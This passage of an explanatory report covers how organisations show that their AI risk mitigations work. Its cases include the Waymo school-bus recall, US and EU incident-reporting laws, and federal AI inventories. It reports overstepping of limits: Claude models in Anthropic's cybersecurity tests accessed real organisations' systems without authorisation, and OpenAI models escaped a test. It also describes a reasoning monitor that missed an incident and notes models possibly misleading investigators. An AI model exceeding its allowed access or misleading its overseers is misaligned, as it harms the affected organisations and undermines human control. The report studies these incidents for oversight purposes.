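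The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review old footage from its bus cameras. It found a series of violations that none of its drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo had separately detected a first case through its own monitoring on 22 September, and in October its engineers analysed a rise in such events.

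#### The cause and the fix

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the fault. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on to clear the road.

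On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The faulty behaviour had appeared only with the August release, so returning to the previous version was an obvious alternative, but the recall report doesn't mention it. Going back might not have ended the violations, since Austin counted them from the first week of school in August, weeks before most cars had the new release.

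#### What happened after the fix

On 20 November, the school district's lawyers reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one of these, a student was still in the road. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without it.

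Later cases don't have that explanation. Community Impact (2025) reported that Waymo received its 20th citation on 1 December. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the Texas Tribune (2026) put the number of tickets at 25 in early March. Another violation on 25 March became part of a second federal investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

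The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, is running that second investigation. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a violation on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, but a change to the car's priorities could hardly have prevented the assistant's wrong answer.

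The citations may also have had more than one cause. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 of them to the software fault, but Austin alone had issued 20 by then. At least eight therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not yet linked them to the fault. Even fully repairing the August fault might have left a good part of the problem unsolved.

#### Whether the fix helped

Austin's figures suggest that violations became less frequent. The district recorded another six tickets in the roughly 15 weeks between its letter and early March, or about 0.4 a week, down from 1.5. However, some of those weeks were holidays, and the figures don't include how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus.

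On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That doesn't necessarily mean the fix failed, because the period after it may be much longer than the period before. If there were 20 violations in the ten weeks before a fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, most would come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70%. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation.

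In December 2025, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the missing denominator, which is how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). NHTSA also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, whether Waymo took any vehicles off the road, and what every related test had found. Any organisation could use these questions to review its own response.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said in December the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January and Austin's cameras record over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But most of the city's traffic isn't Waymo's, so comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires each group's rate of illegal passes per encounter with a school bus.

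#### The request to pause

The district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Writing on NHTSA's behalf on 24 November, Topka (2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) asked Waymo whether it had stopped. Waymo refused to stop because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

Waymo had a reason not to pause, since some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who also pass buses. But a short pause would have limited the damage while Waymo collected evidence about the fix, and the people at risk were children who had no say. The district's condition was harder to defend than a short pause, because no number of tests can guarantee that a car will never break the law.

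Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA's inquiry could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

### A fix is a new mitigation

When Waymo assured the school district in November that the problem was solved, the district had no test result to check that claim against. The recall report includes the phrase "successful validation" but gives no measure, baseline or number of trials. Waymo may have had good evidence internally, but people outside the company could see only that a fix had been listed.

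In early December, the district offered Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses for testing. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and two or three more violations followed. Even a clean result would have been weak evidence that the fix worked, because a short test easily misses a rare fault and a parking lot has no other traffic that could cause errors.

The housing office should treat its own fix the same way. Its checkers write 300 new questions about moving, in wordings that the developers haven't seen. If none of the answers contains the bad advice, the true rate of bad advice on such questions is probably below 1%. The checkers also repeat the original release test, because a new instruction can make other answers worse, as Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short did in April 2026.

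After release, the office can count double applications. There were 170 in the 40 weeks before the fix, or about 34 every eight weeks, and without the assistant's advice there should be about ten in the same period. The office could set its trigger at 19 in the first eight weeks. The count has less than a 1% chance of reaching 19 if the fix works completely, and will almost certainly reach it if the fix does nothing. The new register entry can use these figures for its baseline and pass mark.

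### Security tests that weren't isolated

Sometimes the test itself causes the unexpected outcome. Between January and July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Each test was supposed to be a closed exercise with a fictional target. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

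Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew this. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its defence. To measure what the models could do, it had run the tests without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so there was little other protection when the configuration failed.

#### How the earlier cases came to light

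On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, and it stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. It found three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the organisations involved on 27 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April.

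That search covered about 141,000 test runs, but Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant records quickly, and the agent missed some. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August, when staff were assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it describes in its September 2026 assessment. Software scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

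A quick first search was reasonable because the affected organisations needed a warning, but the quick diagnosis was less reasonable. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models also tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and to act recklessly to finish a task. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote about their beliefs. An organisation can avoid this mistake by telling people at once what happened and calling its explanation provisional.

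#### What changed

Anthropic paused the tests and resumed them with several new measures. Its testing partners must now check before every test that the environment is sealed. Instructions must forbid the model from using the internet, rather than state that none is available. Software monitors each run and can block an action, end the run and alert a person.

Anthropic also tried its new monitors on records of the incidents. The ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. This is more evidence than most announcements of a fix contain, but the monitors haven't yet been shown to work on incidents that their designers didn't know about.

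The models themselves have improved less. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic would therefore still depend on isolation and monitoring if it repeated such a test.

### Duties to report incidents

Anthropic published its incidents voluntarily. Three laws require some developers to report to the authorities.

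| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally applies, with little practical effect before December 2027 |
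| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours after establishing that an incident has occurred | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

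*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models. Both states define them partly by the amount of computing used in training, and California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

The deadlines in Article 73 are the latest a provider may report. It must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so even a well-intentioned quick fix could break this rule. Article 73 is in the same chapter of the Act as the monitoring duty in Article 72, so the postponed definition of a high-risk system limits the effect of both in the same way.

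The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, certain thefts of a model that lead to injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Anthropic's four incidents caused no physical injuries, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so on a plain reading SB 53 probably did not require a report. The lost places on the waiting list fall outside all three laws, unless the assistant counts as high-risk and the authorities see a breach of fundamental rights.

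Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the state laws and the EU's code of practice also require developers to manage and report on risks from models they use only internally. Such a report describes safeguards and remaining risks in advance, so it could cover a test like Anthropic's even if no reportable incident occurs.

### What incident databases can show

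The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported cases, and anyone can submit one. The housing office could search it for chatbots that gave wrong official advice and add the harms it finds to its list, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen.

The database can't show how often AI causes harm, because reporting is voluntary and, as with the office's complaints, the total number of uses is unknown. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have caused more harm, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention.

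MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker that adds severity ratings to this database. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident's severity, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories of harm. Its ratings match experts' about as well as two experts' ratings match each other, but the tracker's developers still advise users to treat trends as indicative. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. One incident can count in several categories, so adding up the categories gives too high a total. The tracker rates single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events.

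#### Reporting beyond frontier models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (October 2026), Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law covers too little because a threshold based on computing power leaves out smaller models that can do damage as agents. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would base coverage on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls, rather than on computing power.

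They would also extend reporting to the whole supply chain, because the developer of a downloadable model can't see what happens on other people's computers. The housing office's supplier couldn't have found the double applications either.

A wider duty would require thousands of small organisations to decide what counts as an incident, and Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards exist for reporting or analysing one. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators, and that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Their remedies include common standards, safeguards against conflicts of interest and systems that make reporting easier. The duty could sensibly start with organisations whose systems affect benefits, health or physical safety, and with a form that a caseworker could complete in ten minutes.

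## Checking an organisation's claims from outside

People outside an organisation usually know a mitigation only from a sentence describing it, such as "Trained staff review the assistant's answers." An auditor, buyer, regulator or journalist can check this claim by asking for the records that staff would have produced while doing the work. For example, if the housing office ran a blind check of 2,300 replies, it should have the marked replies on file.

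The outsider should check one mitigation at a time, starting with the one that matters most. At the housing office, this is the transfer to caseworkers, because it covers the eligibility questions that cause 160 of the 200 harmful errors a week.

### What to ask for

| Claim | Records that support it | Answers that should raise doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | A register entry from before the release, with the harm, the measure, the pass mark and the owner | "We follow a recognised framework"; an owner who has never seen the entry |
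| Tested | A plan with a pass mark, dated before the results; the marked replies with and without the mitigation | A percentage without the number of cases; results only with the mitigation on; a test of a model that the supplier has since replaced |
| Piloted | The dates, the number of users, the stopping rule, the problems found, and minutes of the decision to expand or end the pilot | No problems at all; no end date; "users loved it" |
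| Monitored | The weekly figures, including gaps, and a log of each alarm and what somebody did about it | A picture of a dashboard; nobody remembers the last alarm |

No record is proof by itself, because staff can write or edit it later. Old emails and version histories help show when somebody set a pass mark. The outsider should also choose which records to see. Suppose the office skipped 13 of last year's 52 weekly checks. If she asks for three random weeks, there is a 41% chance that the office has records for all of them. If she asks for ten, the chance is 4%.

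She can then repeat part of the work by re-marking 300 replies that the office's checkers passed, which takes about 15 hours. If she finds no errors, the checkers probably missed errors in fewer than 1% of the replies they passed. It is then unlikely that the office invented the test, but if it reported an error rate of 1%, the true rate could still be nearly 2%.

If a mitigation depends on people, she should also ask for the staff rota. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture doubted whether the department could still staff such oversight. The housing office's transfer needs 150 caseworker hours a week for 1,800 questions. If the rota shows only two caseworkers with 30 hours each, they have two minutes per question instead of five, and may be less accurate than they were in the test.

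Interviews can explain the records but can't replace them. At the public housing agency that Kim and colleagues studied, three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago.

How much an outsider can see depends on her role. A regulator may be able to demand records by law. A buyer has the most influence before signing, when she can make access to test results and weekly figures part of the contract. An auditor sees what her client allows, so she should agree in advance that she picks the samples. A journalist may have to rely on freedom-of-information requests or persuade the organisation to run tests for her, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

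Anyone can test a public assistant by using it. A journalist could send the housing office's assistant 60 invented eligibility questions and count how many it answers itself instead of passing them to a caseworker. She should get about six direct answers if the software recognises 90% of such questions, and about 18 if it recognises only 70%, which is below the pass mark. The test would take up about four and a half hours of caseworkers' time, so she should spread the questions over several weeks and tell the office afterwards which ones were hers.

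### Grading mixed evidence

The outsider should record both what the organisation did and how she knows. A claim is *stated* if she has only the organisation's word for it, *shown* if she has seen the records, and *checked* if she or another independent person has repeated part of the work and got a similar result. For example, a mitigation might have a checked test but only stated monitoring, so it worked when somebody tested it but may not work now.

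She shouldn't average these grades. Suppose an office has nine minor measures whose tests have been checked, and a transfer, meant to deal with most of its harmful errors, whose test is only stated. The average would be high, but nobody outside the office would know whether most of the harmful errors had been dealt with. She should instead identify the claims that the case for release depends on, and set the overall grade no higher than the weakest of them.

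When evidence conflicts, a specific, dated record should usually outweigh a general assurance. For example, NASA's inventory entry about unfinished monitoring outweighs the assurance the agency gave FedScoop. A rise in complaints is a reason to ask for the latest error counts, but it doesn't refute a good test. If the organisation refuses access, the outsider should grade the claim "unknown" and publish the refusal, so that readers don't mistake the grade for a pass or a failure.

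### Two invented disclosures

Suppose two other cities, Northfield and Easton, use similar assistants. Northfield publishes this:

> Our assistant follows a comprehensive responsible-AI framework in line with international standards. We ensure human oversight at every stage, test rigorously before release, and have successfully piloted the service with hundreds of satisfied tenants. We monitor performance continuously to keep our users safe.

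Easton publishes this:

> Software passes eligibility questions to caseworkers. In March, checkers who didn't know where each reply came from found harmful errors in 46 of 2,300 replies without this transfer and 21 of 2,300 with it. We had set a limit of 23 in February. In a 12-week pilot at one branch, caseworkers answered 91% of transferred questions within a day. Our target was 95%, so we hired another caseworker and extended the pilot until we met the target. We now check 300 replies a week, but missed two weeks in August. After an alarm on 14 September, we switched the assistant off for two days. We have not tested our warning banner.

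| Claim | Northfield | Easton |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | No specific measure | A transfer that acts before the tenant sees an answer |
| Tested | Stated, without a result | Stated, with a baseline, counts and a limit |
| Piloted | Stated, with tenants' satisfaction as the only result | Stated, with a target that the office missed at first |
| Monitored | Stated, without a figure | Stated, with two gaps and an alarm |

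Every claim in Easton's column is unverified, and the city could have made up the numbers, but an auditor could check by asking for the 4,600 marked replies. Northfield's text contains almost nothing that anyone could show to be false. Northfield may still be doing good work, so a buyer should send it the questions in the first table before judging it.

Easton's disclosure has weaknesses too. The fall from 46 errors to 21 is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 21 errors in 2,300 replies, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, above the 1% its limit allows. Extending a pilot "until we met it" is also a poor rule, because one good week could be enough to end the pilot. The auditor should ask for every weekly figure from the extension and the months since. Even if all of this holds up, the banner has been listed but not tested.

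### What companies report

Real disclosures tend to resemble Northfield's. The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 countries began in 2023, includes a voluntary scheme for organisations to publish how they manage AI risks. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and added interviews and a survey with 110 responses. Most of the organisations didn't clearly distinguish measures already in use from planned or piloted ones. They described safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) but rarely gave error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the scheme's questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something.

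The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the scheme, launched a revised version, HAIP 2.0, in May 2026. The new version combines tick-boxes with written descriptions, which makes answers easier to compare. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers the first 31 reports, which organisations submitted between June and September.

The newest figures, from OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026), show that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This is a serious gap because the same model may run both an agent that can only read a calendar and one that can pay invoices.

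These figures are based on what organisations wrote about themselves, and the OECD does not review or verify submissions before it publishes them. The organisations took part voluntarily, and they range from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to a preparatory school in Korea, each counting once. The figures therefore can't show how common a practice is among AI developers, or whether it works.

### What US agencies report

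US federal agencies must report on their AI safeguards, but many leave required fields blank. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the 2025 inventories, in which 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and designated 445 as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

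*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website built from the government's data file, gives totals for each safeguard across all 445 high-impact uses, some of which were not yet deployed.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 |
| Way to appeal | 16 | 78 | 317 |

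Agencies marked appeals as not applicable for the remaining 34 uses. Neither a blank nor an entry of "in place" proves whether an agency has a safeguard. The website describes the result as seven in ten agencies staying silent, but the figure is a share of systems, so a few large agencies could account for most of the blanks. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 uses, and the 2025 file may not include the 90 entries the department completed in 2026.

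#### Changing what counts

An agency can also improve its compliance rate by changing what it counts. If four of its ten high-impact uses meet the requirements and it relabels the other six as not high-impact, compliance rises from 40% to 100% with no new safeguards. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. At least some of the downgrades reflect a narrower official definition, and agencies upgraded another eight uses.

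The definition of "high-impact" AI is still changing. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in* (2026). An outsider should therefore ask for a list of reclassified systems, with the reason for each.

#### Checks by others

Independent checks of these reports are much rarer. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI uses by April 2026. In September its inspector general, an independent watchdog within the agency, concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general's conclusion deserves more weight than the agency's own report that it had no high-impact uses.

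Outside critics can also check an inventory against the rules. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Such criticism can show what an inventory omits, but usually not whether a safeguard works. Watchdogs and critics tend to look where they expect trouble, so their findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole government.

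### Plans and rehearsals elsewhere

In medicine, Dolin and colleagues, who argue for formal statistical monitoring, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. A plan shows that monitoring is listed, but the share of tools whose makers follow one could be lower than 9%. Hospitals may also monitor tools whose makers supplied no plan, and the 9% would not include these.

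Preparation for incidents also seems weak. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reported that 71% of organisations had not rehearsed responding to an AI incident. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology. An outsider can easily check a single organisation by asking for the date of its last rehearsal and a list of what went wrong.

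### Does grading reward paperwork?

An organisation can do well in this kind of assessment by keeping good files. A large supplier can pay somebody to write register entries, while a small office whose staff catch errors by talking to each other may have few records. Kim and colleagues also worry that organisations could use assessments for "performative compliance", going through the process mainly for show.

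The tools that organisations use to assess themselves have a similar problem. The 2025 review by Kuehnert and colleagues found no evidence of usability or effectiveness in about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools. They looked for evidence in the tools themselves, so some may have support elsewhere, and a tool without evidence may still be useful. But an outsider who hears that an organisation completed a responsible-AI checklist can conclude only that somebody filled it in.

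One remedy is to publish the assessments. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether regular publication would put pressure on organisations through their reputation and their customers. But Bogen and colleagues found that in the first HAIP reports, some developers of the largest models relied heavily on their own policy documents and stayed vague about how the policies worked in practice, despite intense public scrutiny. A third of all the reports used links extensively, and a company can change a linked page after readers have relied on it. Publication helps more if the report itself contains dated figures. Bogen and colleagues also want organisations to disclose which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place, and what it found.

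An assessor who can see the records is harder to fool, because faking 4,600 marked replies takes far more work than writing a paragraph. Access to records also helps the small office, if the assessor accepts a rough spreadsheet with real counts and doesn't insist on a polished report.

The best remedy is to measure outcomes, because good files don't change how many wrong answers a tester gets. If ten cities used such assistants, an outsider could put the same 460 questions to each and compare the error rates of the five best-graded cities with those of the other five. That makes 2,300 answers per group, roughly enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% one. A real study would need more cities, because one assistant's answers tend to resemble each other. If the well-graded cities did no better, buyers should stop relying on the grades. The outsider has to define a harmful error herself,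 so that no city can choose a flattering definition.

### Why firms avoid outside assessment

One of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to a third-party assessment. The lawyer argued that internal teams often know the business and the AI system better. That is probably true, but internal teams also have more to lose from a bad result. Since the lawyer works inside a company, the remark is better evidence of how people in companies view outside assessment than of what outside assessors can find.

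Participants also mentioned the time and money that an assessment takes. The seven interviews at the public housing agency took at most 14 hours in all, but gathering data and test results, which Kim and colleagues did not do, would probably take far longer. Participants suggested concentrating on high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they know little about, and replacing some interviews with emails. Emails would save time but also let an organisation polish its answers.

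Firms with good practices may gain little from the extra work of proving it if readers can't tell a careful report from an empty one. Firms with poor practices have a reason to resist comparison. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may oppose stricter formats that would expose gaps, and that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the HAIP reporting scheme had submitted a report themselves. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers consider whether suppliers publish meaningful reports when choosing between them. A city could go further and refuse to buy an AI assistant unless the supplier provides test results with and without each main mitigation.

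Three of the experts thought firms would be more willing to accept a process designed for their own industry. Two also wanted assessors to keep working with an organisation to help it improve. This would make an assessment more useful, but an assessor who had spent a year advising the housing office would be assessing her own advice. The office could avoid this by hiring one person to advise it and another to assess it.

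Kim and colleagues propose assessing systems early, when problems are cheaper to fix. They think assessing the document-tagging tool at the idea stage would have made its failure less costly, because its makers had not adequately consulted its intended users. But a team has no test results or monitoring records at that stage, so an early assessment can find a bad idea but can't confirm that a mitigation works.
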